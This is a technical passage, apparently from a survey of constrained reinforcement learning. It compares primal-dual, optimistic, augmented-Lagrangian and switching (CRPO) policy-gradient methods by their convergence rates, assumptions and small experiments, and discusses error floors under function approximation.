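| 2, warm start | $\epsilon^{-2.75}$ | $\epsilon^{-4.75}$ |
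| $K$, warm start | $\epsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}$ | $\epsilon^{-(4+3/2^K)}$ |

Most of the gain comes from the first few inner steps. At $\epsilon=0.01$, one step per round takes about ten million evaluations and two take about 630,000, counting both steps. (Without dual regularisation, the algorithm recovers the policy from the average of all multipliers. This is much cheaper than averaging policies, because there is only one number per constraint.)

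With the multiplier at 0, the warm start first targets the policy that maximises reward and entropy, ignoring the constraint. Training therefore begins by almost solving the unconstrained problem, and the theorem does not cover violations before the recovery loop ends.

A user can recognise several failures from the training logs. If the multiplier settles at a positive value inside its interval while utility stays below the threshold by a constant amount that matches $\mu\lambda$, the shortfall is regularisation bias, and lowering $\mu$ reduces it. If the policy and the multiplier keep circling, the step sizes are too large for the amount of regularisation. If the recovered policy's utility differs clearly from that of the last training policy, tracking is probably poor, and a smaller $\beta$ or a larger $K$ improves it. If tiny changes in the multiplier produce very different policies,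 $\tau$ is too small for the accuracy of the multiplier.

### The experiments and their limits

Lu and colleagues first tested the $K=1$ method, using exact values, on the two-action problem where NPG-PD had oscillated. The new method settled with $\tau=\mu=\beta=0.01$, 950 training rounds and 50 recovery steps. They report that it converged to zero violation, but the regularised solution of this problem has a shortfall of about 0.01, so that claim can only be accurate to within that amount.

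The other tests were two small grid worlds. In the first, with 21 states and four actions, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding a chasm. In the second, with 25 states and two actions, it descends towards a treasure past two landmines. The second has $\gamma=0.9$ and a utility threshold of 9.99 out of a possible 10, which allows only very rare contact with a landmine. The comparison included RPG-PD, the accelerated dual descent of Ying and colleagues, the regularised method of Müller and colleagues, and one optimistic and one augmented Lagrangian method. Each method used the grid-search settings with the smallest optimality gap among those whose final violation was at most 0.001. The new method converged fastest and did not oscillate.

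These experiments are encouraging evidence for the algorithm, but they hardly test the theorems. Both grid worlds start the agent in a uniformly random state, so the coverage assumption holds and the main theoretical advantage of the new analysis makes no difference. The step sizes were also far outside the proven range. With $\tau=\mu=0.0001$, as in the grid-world runs, the proof requires $\beta$ to be at most about $2\times10^{-7}$ on the treasure problem, but the smallest value in the grid search was 0.0001, about 500 times larger. The theory is evidently very conservative here, and nobody has yet explained why the larger steps work. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks to future work.

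### Comparing the rates

The next table follows the comparison that Lu and colleagues published with their method. It covers problems with few enough states to list and counts exact policy gradient evaluations, omitting constants and, for the polynomial rates, logarithms. All the guarantees are for a single final policy.

| Method | Evaluations | Constraints | Inner loop | Coverage, according to Lu and colleagues |
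|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | several | yes | needed |
| Ying and colleagues | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | one | yes | needed |
| Gladin and colleagues | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | several | yes | needed |
| RPG-PD | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | one | no | needed |
| Müller and colleagues, finite horizon | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | several | no | not needed |
| Lu and colleagues, long inner loop | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | several | yes | not needed |
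| Lu and colleagues, $K=1$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | several | no | not needed |
| Lu and colleagues, $K=1$, warm start | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | several | no | not needed |

The coverage column is open to dispute. Ding describes RPG-PD as not requiring an exploratory starting distribution, and its main theorem lists only the Slater condition. The published comparison is also inconsistent, since it marks the version of RPG-PD for large state spaces as not needing coverage. The stated assumptions for the cutting-plane method are a Slater policy, a unique regularised optimum and uniform ergodicity. Uniform ergodicity, which is also a strong condition but different from coverage, requires the state distribution under each regularised optimal policy to converge at a geometric rate from any starting state.

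If RPG-PD does not need coverage, the improvement over it is in speed, from $\epsilon^{-6}$ to $\epsilon^{-3.5}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 300 times fewer evaluations. The logarithmic rates depend better on $\epsilon$ than either of these, but the rate for several constraints includes a factor of $1/\zeta$, which is ten million for the constant that the proof permits.

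## Optimistic, augmented Lagrangian and switching methods

Regularisation stops the policy and the multiplier from circling by changing the problem, so the weights $\tau$ and $\mu$ must be kept small, which slows convergence. Three other kinds of method keep the original problem: optimistic methods change the direction of each step, augmented Lagrangian methods add a penalty that is zero at the solution, and switching methods use no multiplier.

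### Optimistic updates

In NPG-PD, the policy responds to the current multiplier and the multiplier to the current policy, and by the time either has moved, so has the other. An optimistic update tries to anticipate this. It assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time, so it replaces the current gradient $G_k$ with

$$G_k+(G_k-G_{k-1})=2G_k-G_{k-1}.$$

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, apply this to both variables. In utility form, the version that works directly on policies is

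$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(2Q_k-Q_{k-1})(s,a)\big),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k-\eta\,(2V_g^{(k)}-V_g^{(k-1)}-b)\big]_+,$$

where $Q_k$ is the action value of $\pi_k$ for the reward $r+\lambda_k g$.

In the example with fast and careful actions and $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 0.12% per update near the solution, whereas with NPG-PD it grows by the same percentage. It shrinks roughly as fast as with entropy regularisation at $\tau=0.05$, but there is no entropy weight to choose.

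Larger steps make NPG-PD diverge faster, but they help the optimistic method converge faster. At $\eta=1$, its errors near the solution shrink by about 23% per update. Starting from equal probabilities and a multiplier of 0, the probability $p$ of playing fast peaks at 0.91 on the third update and stays within about 0.01 of 0.6 from the twentieth onwards. Above $\eta\approx1.18$, the errors grow instead of shrinking.

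Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier step optimistic does not guarantee convergence in general, although it would allow any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the policy. In the two-action example with $\eta=0.1$, if only one of the two steps is optimistic, the run circles the solution at an almost constant distance, which grows by about 0.0003% per update.

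The convergence proof for ReLOAD covers a different version of the algorithm, which updates occupancy measures instead of policies. The Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, so the theory of convex-concave games applies, and the last iterate converges for any $\eta$ between 0 and ½. The proof gives no rate. A companion theorem gives a linear rate but assumes strong monotonicity, a form of curvature that the Lagrangian lacks because it is linear in both variables. Each update must also return a valid occupancy measure, which requires solving an optimisation problem with one flow equation per state.

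The policy version avoids that drawback but has no convergence proof. With neural networks, each gradient comes from a different batch of sampled states, so the difference between successive gradients reflects changes in the data as well as in the values. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore keep a copy of the previous value network and evaluate both networks on the current batch. On a problem with two states, reusing the old gradient worked nearly as well, but on large control tasks it did much worse.

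ReLOAD was tested on a simulated walker that must move forward while keeping its height below a limit. With the ordinary method, the agent typically ended up either lying down or walking normally and violating the limit. ReLOAD produced a kneeling walk. This task and four others were chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, so the results show that optimism helps against oscillation but don't show that oscillation is common.

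### OPG-PD and its linear rate

Ding proves a rate for an optimistic method that updates policies directly. OPG-PD (optimistic policy gradient primal-dual) keeps two copies of each variable. One copy makes a prediction with the old gradient, and the other takes the real step with the gradient measured at the prediction:

$$\pi_t=\mathcal P\big(\hat\pi_t+\eta\,Q_{t-1}\big),\qquad \hat\pi_{t+1}=\mathcal P\big(\hat\pi_t+\eta\,Q_t\big),$$

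$$\lambda_t=\mathcal P_\Lambda\big(\hat\lambda_t-\eta\,(V_g^{(t-1)}-b)\big),\qquad \hat\lambda_{t+1}=\mathcal P_\Lambda\big(\hat\lambda_t-\eta\,(V_g^{(t)}-b)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal P$ projects onto valid probabilities, as in PG-PD. If the projections change nothing, substituting one line into the other gives $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t+\eta(2Q_t-Q_{t-1})$, the same optimistic step as before. Each update needs only one new gradient, because the prediction reuses the previous one.

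Besides the Slater condition, the theorem assumes that every state has positive starting probability, that the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/(4|A|)$ and satisfies other limits, and that all optimal policies have the same state visitation distribution. The example of the robot with two corridors violates the last assumption if both corridors earn the same reward, because turning left and turning right are then equally good but lead to different states.

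Under these assumptions, a squared distance between $(\hat\pi_t,\hat\lambda_t)$ and the set of solutions is at most $(1+C)^{-t}$. The number of updates needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ therefore grows as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with $\epsilon^{-6}$ for RPG-PD, the regularised method from the same paper.

The constant $C$ can make the bound shrink very slowly. It contains $\eta^2$, $\rho_{\min}^3$ (where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability) and the square of a problem-dependent number $c$. With two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\xi=1$, a uniform start and $c=1$, the bound takes more than $10^{17}$ updates to fall by a factor of ten. Lu and colleagues object that the rate depends on potentially unbounded constants.

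Near-ties between actions are a typical reason for such constants to be bad. If we add a third action to the two-action example, with utility 0.5 and reward $0.5-\delta$, it is worse than the other two by only $\delta$ at $\lambda=1$, so the gradient lowers its probability very slowly. Removing a probability of 0.1 takes about $0.15/(\eta\delta)$ updates, which is 1,500 for $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$ and grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. The harm is small, because playing the third action 10% of the time lowers the Lagrangian value by only 0.0001. But the theorem measures distance to the optimal policies, so that 10% counts in full.

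In Ding's experiments, OPG-PD did far better than its theorem guarantees. With step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance to the optimal policy fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and it fell fastest with the largest step. The theorem does not cover a step size of 0.2 for any discount factor, because its limit is at most 1/8 when there are two or more actions. In a comparison of four methods at $\eta=0.1$, OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward, while NPG-PD ended on a policy that violated the constraint.

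### The augmented Lagrangian

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, bring this classical tool to CMDPs with a guarantee for the final policy. For one constraint and a penalty size $\beta>0$, the function is

$$L^\beta(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi(\rho)-\frac\beta2\Big[b+\frac\lambda\beta-V_g^\pi(\rho)\Big]_+^2+\frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}.$$

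If the utility is below $b+\lambda/\beta$, the augmented Lagrangian equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus $\tfrac\beta2(V_g-b)^2$. Above that level, extra utility does not increase its value. With several constraints, each has its own penalty and multiplier terms.

Round $t$ of the algorithm has two parts:

1. Find a policy $\pi_{t+1}$ whose value of $L^\beta(\cdot,\lambda_t)$ is within $\epsilon_t$ of the maximum, where $\epsilon_t$ shrinks as $1/t^2$.
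2. Set $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\frac\beta2\big(V_g^{\pi_{t+1}}(\rho)-b-\zeta\big)$, where $\zeta=\big[V_g^{\pi_{t+1}}(\rho)-b-\lambda_t/\beta\big]_+$.

The slack term $\zeta$ is zero unless the policy exceeds the threshold by more than $\lambda_t/\beta$. When the policy does exceed it by that much, the formula reduces to $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t/2$, so the multiplier never falls by more than half in one round, however safe the policy is, and never becomes negative.

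The gradient of $L^\beta$ shows why the policy settles. It is an ordinary policy gradient for the pseudo-reward

$$r(s,a)+\big[\lambda+\beta\,(b-V_g^\pi(\rho))\big]_+\,g(s,a).$$

The bracket acts as the weight on utility. In the ordinary Lagrangian, this weight changes only when the multiplier does, but here it rises as soon as the policy becomes less safe. In the two-action example with $\beta=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the weight is 2 at $p=0.9$, so the careful action is better, and 0 at $p=0.5$, so the fast action is better. The two actions are equally good at $p=0.7$, which is the solution of the subproblem.

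In general the solution is $p=0.6+(1-\lambda)/\beta$, unless this exceeds 1. At the correct multiplier $\lambda=1$, it is exactly 0.6. The penalty thus breaks the tie between policies without the shortfall that dual regularisation causes. While $p$ is below 1, each multiplier update halves the distance between $\lambda$ and 1. With exact subproblem solutions, the run looks like this:

| Round | $p$ with $\beta=1$ | $p$ with $\beta=5$ | $p$ with $\beta=20$ |
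|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.613 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

There is no circling, but every policy in the run falls slightly short of the threshold, because the multiplier approaches 1 from below.

### What the augmented Lagrangian theorem costs

The main theorem is that $T=O(1/\epsilon^2)$ rounds are enough for the final policy to be within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in both reward and constraint. The proof rewrites the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which the algorithm never computes, and turns the inequality constraint into an equality, $V_g-z=b$ with $z\ge0$. The augmented Lagrangian is then jointly concave in the occupancy measure and $z$, so standard theory for convex problems applies. Maximising over $z$ gives exactly the slack term $\zeta$.

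This count assumes a method for solving the subproblems. Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent, the policy step of OPG-PD without the prediction. Its usual analysis relies on a fixed reward, but here the pseudo-reward changes with every policy. They instead use concavity in the occupancy measure to show that the error after $K$ steps is of order $1/K$. The argument requires every state to have positive starting probability.

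Round $t$ needs accuracy of order $1/t^2$ and therefore about $t^2$ gradient steps. The total over $T$ rounds is of order $T^3$, or $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations, since $T$ is of order $\epsilon^{-2}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, leaving out constants, this is 100 rounds and about 340,000 evaluations. For problems with few states, dual descent already had a better proven rate of $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-2})$.

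The theorem holds for every $\beta>0, so the penalty size affects the constants but not the exponent. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the bound on the shortfall after a given number of rounds, but it also increases the subproblem's curvature, so the inner step size must shrink roughly in proportion. For two states with a uniform start, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $b=5$ and $\lambda=0$, the prescribed step is about $9\times10^{-6}$ at $\beta=1$ and about a ninth of that at $\beta=10$. Even at $\beta=1$, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 1 on the first subproblem only after nearly eight billion steps.

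Sampling noise also limits how large $\beta$ can be. Ordinary estimates of $Q_r$, $Q_g$ and $V_g$ are enough to compute the pseudo-reward gradient, but an error in $V_g$ changes the effective multiplier by $\beta$ times as much. With $\beta=20$, an error of 0.05 changes it by 1, which is as large as the correct multiplier in the example.

If the shortfall hardly changes from round to round, $\beta$ is probably too small or the inner loop stops too early. Running the inner loop for longer at a fixed multiplier shows which is the cause. If the policy jumps between safe and unsafe behaviour within one round, the inner step size is too large for the chosen $\beta$.

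Lu and colleagues compared the augmented Lagrangian method with several others in a small grid world with a cliff, after tuning each by grid search. The augmented Lagrangian method converged without noticeable oscillation, as did RPG-PD and the dual method of Ying and colleagues. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and then converged. They also ran the framework with neural policies on continuous control tasks.

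### Switching between reward and constraint

CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation), from Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, has no multiplier. With a tolerance $\omega$, each iteration works as follows:

1. Estimate the values of the current policy for the reward and for every utility.
2. If every utility is at least its threshold minus $\omega$, add the policy to a set $\mathcal N_0$ and take one policy step to increase reward.
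3. Otherwise, pick any constraint that fails this test and take one policy step to increase its utility.

CRPO returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal N_0$. Its steps can use any policy optimiser, but the theorem assumes the natural policy gradient. The robust method of Ma and colleagues switches in a similar way.

In the two-action example, a reward step adds the step size $\alpha$ to the log-odds of playing fast, and a utility step subtracts it. With $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a starting policy of $p=0.5$, the policy climbs to $p=0.646$, exceeds the limit of 0.65 at $p=0.668$, and then alternates between these two values. NPG-PD reacts more slowly. From the same starting policy, with a multiplier of 0 and steps of 0.1, it reaches $p\approx0.95$ before the multiplier is large enough to bring $p$ back down. Xu and colleagues stress that the main advantage of switching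 is its immediate response to constraint violations.

After 1,000 iterations, $\mathcal N_0$ contains 503 policies, and 497 of them have $p=0.646$. A random draw from $\mathcal N_0$ therefore almost always has a shortfall of 0.046, close to the full tolerance. This is natural when the constraint binds, because the algorithm keeps raising reward until the policy uses up the tolerance. Raising the threshold by $\omega$ in advance offsets the shortfall. During training, 497 of the 1,000 policies violate even the relaxed constraint.

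For softmax policies with one score per state-action pair, the theorem bounds both errors with high probability:

$$V_r^\star-\mathbb E[V_r^{\text{out}}]\quad\text{and}\quad b-\mathbb E[V_g^{\text{out}}]\quad\text{are at most of order}\quad \frac{\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

The expectation is over the random draw from $\mathcal N_0$. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ policy updates. Each update uses close to order $T$ steps of temporal-difference learning, which estimates values from single transitions. The total number of these steps is therefore close to order $\epsilon^{-4}$.

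The tolerance must be of the same order as the error bound. With exact values, the reason comes down to one inequality. Let $\mathcal N_1$ be the set of iterations that raise utility. In each of them the policy's utility is more than $\omega$ below the threshold, while the best constrained policy $\pi^\star$ meets it, so the step moves the policy towards $\pi^\star$. Adding up the changes in KL divergence, as in the proof for NPG-PD, gives

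$$\sum_{t\in\mathcal N_0}\big(V_r^\star-V_r^{(t)}\big)+\omega\,|\mathcal N_1|\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}_0}{\alpha}+k\,\alpha\,T,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_0$ is the initial divergence and $k$ depends on the horizon. With $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, the right side is of order $\sqrt T$. If $\omega$ is a large enough multiple of $1/\sqrt T$, then $\omega T/2$ exceeds the right side. Either fewer than half of the iterations raise utility, which leaves many stored policies with a small average gap, or the first sum is negative, which means that the stored policies earn more than $V_r^\star$ on average. If $\omega$ is too small, the inequality no longer rules out a run that spends nearly all its iterations on utility.

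Setting the tolerance exactly by the theorem's formula would be a mistake in a large problem. With 1,000 states, ten actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the tolerance after 100,000 iterations is 10, which is the whole range of possible values, so every policy would pass the test. Reducing the tolerance to 0.5 takes 40 million iterations.

Xu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5 in their experiments on two simulated control tasks, each with two constraints. Averaged over ten random seeds, CRPO tracked the limits almost exactly. A primal-dual baseline with a tuned multiplier step also eventually met the constraints, but it tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely before then and earned less reward. They report that CRPO's results changed little over a wide range of tolerances, while the baseline was very sensitive to its step size.

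Drawing a policy at random from $\mathcal N_0$ is safer than drawing one from an NPG-PD mixture because every policy in $\mathcal N_0$ has passed the test individually. If the values are accurate, only the passing policy with the highest reward needs to be stored, since its reward is at least the average that the theorem bounds. The last policy has no such guarantee. In the example, it has $p=0.646$ or $p=0.668$, depending on whether the number of updates is even or odd.

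### Choosing a method

| Method | Constraints | Main settings | Inner loop | Policy covered by the theorem | Rate with few states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPG-PD | one | step size | no | last | power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ updates, constant can be very bad |
| ReLOAD, occupancy version | several | step size | a projection at every update | last | none stated |
| Augmented Lagrangian | several | penalty, inner step size and accuracy | yes | last | $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations |
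| CRPO | several | step size, tolerance | value estimation only | random draw from those that passed | $\epsilon^{-2}$ policy updates |

(Ding says that the theory for OPG-PD extends readily to several constraints, but the published theorem covers one.)

CRPO is the natural first choice for someone with little time for tuning. Its tolerance is in the same units as the utility, so the acceptable shortfall is a direct guide to its value, whereas a multiplier's step size has no such interpretation. CRPO is less attractive when there are several constraints, because it repairs one violated constraint at a time, and a step that helps one can hurt another. The augmented Lagrangian increases the penalty on every violated constraint in the same step.

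If a good unconstrained optimiser is already available and long inner loops are practical, the augmented Lagrangian uses that optimiser well and returns a single policy. Dual descent also suits this case. If inner loops take too much computation, the policy version of ReLOAD needs the fewest changes to an existing primal-dual program, although it has no convergence proof. The occupancy version is hard to recommend for practical use, since Lu and colleagues point out that it takes more computation than solving the linear programme directly.

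OPG-PD and the regularised methods are the single-loop options with a proven convergence rate for the final policy. OPG-PD is preferable for high accuracy on a small problem with clear differences between actions, because it has no regularisation bias. The regularised single-loop method of Lu and colleagues has the more informative guarantee when some actions are nearly tied, there are several constraints, or training never starts from some states.

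## Large state spaces and restricted policy classes

Most of the guarantees so far are for policies with one parameter per state-action pair, which is too many to store for a machine with $2^{100}$ states. With only $d$ parameters, an update that improves the policy in one state also changes it in others. More training does not remove the resulting error, so the error bounds for large problems include a fixed term as well as a term that shrinks with the number of updates.

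In a log-linear policy, the $d$ parameters are weights on the features $\phi(s,a)$. A policy belongs to the wider class of general smooth policies if $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ changes by at most $\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|$ when the parameters change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. A log-linear policy whose feature vectors have length at most $B$ meets this condition with $\beta=B^2$. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, neural networks with bounded weights meet it too. However, they also need smooth activation functions, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where the input to a ReLU crosses zero.

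### The update as a regression

With a softmax table, the natural gradient solves a regression that fits the advantages exactly. With fewer parameters the regression is still there, but the fit is usually imperfect. Ding and colleagues fit the reward and the utility separately:

$$w_r\approx\arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\Big[\big(A_r(s,a)-w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big],$$

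and likewise $w_g$ for the utility. Here $\nu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the current policy visits in training. The policy step is then

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(w_r+\lambda w_g\big),$$

and the multiplier step stays as it was. The regression has $d$ unknowns, however many states there are.

For a log-linear policy, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ minus its average under the policy in that state. One can also fit the action values $Q$ to the raw features $\phi$, because adding the same number to every action's score in a state leaves a softmax policy unchanged.

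An example with two states, A and B, shows what goes wrong. The actions are again fast and careful. At the current multiplier, fast is better than careful by 1 in A and worse by 1 in B. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of playing fast, which applies in both states. It currently plays both actions equally often and spends 99% of its time in A, while the best policy would spend half its time in each state.

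The regression gives the visit-weighted average of the two differences, $0.99-0.01=0.98$. The mean-square error is only 0.0099 on the current policy's data, but it is 0.49 over the states that the best policy visits, because the fitted direction favors fast in B, where careful is better. Collecting more data from the current policy would only confirm the value of 0.98.

Ding and colleagues split the error accordingly. The estimation error $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the amount by which the computed $w$'s mean-square error exceeds the exact minimiser's on the current policy's data. It comes from finite samples and unfinished optimisation. The transfer error $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the exact minimiser's mean-square error over the states and actions of the best policy. In the example, exact regression has $\epsilon_{\text{est}}=0$ and $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}=0.49$.

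The states the best policy visits matter because the performance difference lemma averages the current policy's advantages over them. If the update replaces the advantages with a linear fit, the fit's average error over these states appears in the proof. This average is at most the square root of the mean-square error, so the theorem contains $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$.

### A rate plus a floor

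For general smooth policies, with both step sizes equal to $1/\sqrt T$ and the regression solutions limited to length $W$, Ding and colleagues prove that the expected average optimality gap is at most

$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^5\sqrt T}+\frac{(\xi+2)\,\Delta}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad C=1+\log|A|+\frac{5\beta W^2}{\xi}.$$

The two regression errors enter through

$$\Delta=\Big(\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{est}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{1/2}+\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/2},$$

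where the constant $\kappa$ measures how well the training data cover the best policy's features. The bound on the average violation has the same form, with a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ in the first term and $(2+\xi)/(1-\gamma)$ in front of $\Delta$. For log-linear policies fitted to $Q$, the floor is larger by a factor of $2\sqrt{|A|}$, since the theorem then measures the errors over uniformly chosen actions.

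If $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=1$, values run up to 10 and the transfer error contributes $300\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ to the gap bound. Keeping this term below 0.5 requires $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ to be at most $2.8\times10^{-6}$, a typical error of 0.0017 per advantage. With the transfer error of the two-state example, the term would be 210, far above any possible gap. The corresponding term in the violation bound is ten times smaller, at $30\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$.

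The part of the bound that shrinks with $T$ is also worse. With two actions and the optimistic value $\beta W^2=1$, it takes $1.8\times10^{12}$ updates to fall to 0.5, compared with 1.96 million for the tabular softmax. The tabular proof uses the fact that every exact policy step raises the Lagrangian value. The proof here has to approximate the change in $\log\pi$ linearly, which adds an error from the curvature at each step.

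The theorem measures the gap from the best policy overall, not just the best in the class, so the error floor must include any loss from restricting the class. For instance, if every policy in the class falls short of the constraint threshold by at least 0.2, the floor on the violation is at least 0.2.

In practice, the floor appears as a plateau in reward or utility that smaller step sizes do not move. If more data or more optimisation per regression lowers the plateau, estimation error was the cause. If only new features or a larger network help, the cause was probably transfer error. (Like the tabular theorem, this 2023 result averages over training, so the oscillation of NPG-PD can look like poor performance in the latest policy. The running averages are the right thing to check here.)

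### What the assumptions mean and how to test them

The assumption that $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is small is called compatible function approximation. It holds exactly for softmax tables and for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. It fails when the policy cannot distinguish states that need different behaviour, such as A and B. The regression error on fresh data from the current policy is easy to measure but can be badly misleading, as the 0.0099 was. A better test measures the error on states from other sources, such as demonstrations by a competent operator or runs of the best feasible policy found so far. This is still a proxy, because nobody knows which states the best policy visits.

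Bounded mismatch connects the error that can be measured with the one that matters. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of state-action pairs from which training runs start, and let $\nu^\star$ be the distribution for the best policy. If the exact fit has a mean-square error of $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ on the current policy's data, Ding and colleagues show that

$$\epsilon_{\text{bias}}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{\nu^\star}{\nu_0}\right\|_\infty\epsilon_{\text{approx}}.$$

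The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the current policy may spend as little as a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its time near its starting points. In the two-state example, where we can compare visits directly, the best policy visits B 50 times as often as the current policy, and $50\times0.0099=0.495$ is almost exactly the transfer error.

For the estimation error, a milder condition is enough. The relative condition number $\kappa$ compares the two distributions only through the features:

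$$\kappa=\sup_w\frac{\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}\big[(w^\top x)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\nu_0}\big[(w^\top x)^2\big]},$$

where $x$ is the vector of regression inputs. If training starts in A 99% of the time, the single shared parameter gives $\kappa=1$, because the input is the same in both states. Giving B its own parameter removes the transfer error completely but raises $\kappa$ to 50, which multiplies the effect of any estimation error by about 7. More expressive features therefore need better data.

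The constant $\kappa$ is at most the largest squared length of $x$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E_{\nu_0}[xx^\top]$, so the user can bound it without knowing the best policy. If that eigenvalue is close to zero, samples from the starting distribution provide little information about some combination of features. The user can choose $\nu_0$ freely under the theorem, so in a simulator they can fix this by starting more runs from unusual states and actions. This isn't possible when the starting state is fixed, as with a robot that always starts from its charging dock.

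Fisher non-degeneracy is the stronger requirement that, for some constant $\mu_F>0$, every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is at least $\mu_F$ at every parameter vector. Every change in the parameters then has a noticeable effect on the policy, and the regression has a single solution that gradient descent finds quickly.

Lu and colleagues point out that log-linear policies do not satisfy Fisher non-degeneracy. In the one-state example, the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)$, which tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Entropy regularisation does not help much. With $\tau=0.05$ and a multiplier of 0, the optimal policy has log-odds of 20, so $p(1-p)$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$. The problem is hard to avoid when there are finitely many actions, because a problem with one constraint has an optimal policy that is deterministic in all but at most one state.

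Gaussian policies behave better because the noise they add to a computed action stays the same size throughout training. Ding and colleagues list Gaussian policies, neural softmax policies and some other neural policies as classes that satisfy the condition. For neural softmax policies, this presumably requires bounded weights. If the output weights can grow without limit while the hidden features stay bounded, the policy can become as deterministic as in the example.

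One can test the condition by tracking the smallest eigenvalue of an estimated Fisher matrix during training, but this is difficult for large networks. An estimate from $n$ sampled actions has rank at most $n$, so with a million parameters and 100,000 samples, at least 900,000 eigenvalues are zero regardless of the true matrix. For log-linear policies, Ding and colleagues replace the condition in their sample-based theorem with a lower bound on the eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$. This matrix uses the raw features, so it need not shrink as the policy becomes deterministic. Its smallest eigenvalue is always at least $1-\gamma$ times its value under $\nu_0$, so a single check before training is enough.

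Gradient domination means that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. For a fixed multiplier, a common form of the condition is

$$\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)-L(\pi_\theta,\lambda)\ \le\ c_1\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\pi_\theta,\lambda)\|+c_2,$$

and the weak version allows $c_2>0$. It rules out bad local optima, although the function need not be concave. In the one-state example with $\lambda=0$, the left side is $1-p$ and the gradient is $p(1-p)$, so $c_1$ has to be at least $1/p$. Near $p=0$ no fixed constant is large enough: at $p=0.001$ the gradient is only about 0.001, but the policy is almost as bad as possible.

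The other assumptions imply this one. Suppose that $\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|\le G$ and that the fitted combined advantage has transfer error $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$, measured on the best policy for the given $\lambda$. The regression solution is $w=(1-\gamma)F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, so its length is at most $(1-\gamma)\|\nabla_\theta L\|/\mu_F$. Inserting the fit into the performance difference lemma gives the inequality with

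$$c_1=\frac{G}{\mu_F},\qquad c_2=\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

One can test the condition by training from several initial policies, with the multiplier held fixed, until the gradients are negligible, and then comparing the Lagrangian values. The condition is false if the values differ by more than $c_2$ could explain, but even if they agree, it may still fail at policies the runs did not reach.

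### C-PG and deterministic policies

C-PG, which dates from 2024, takes gradient domination as its starting point. Given that assumption, it does not need entropy to steer the policy, so it regularises only the multiplier. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to deterministic policies. In utility form, its objective is $L(\pi_\theta,\lambda)+\tfrac\mu2\lambda^2$. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is

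$$\lambda=\frac1\mu\big[b-V_g^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\big]_+,$$

and inserting it leaves the policy with the problem

$$\max_\theta\ V_r^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)-\frac1{2\mu}\big[b-V_g^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\big]_+^2.$$

C-PG is a primal-dual method for solving a problem with a quadratic penalty for each constraint. It alternates plain gradient steps on the policy and the multipliers, without solving either problem completely.

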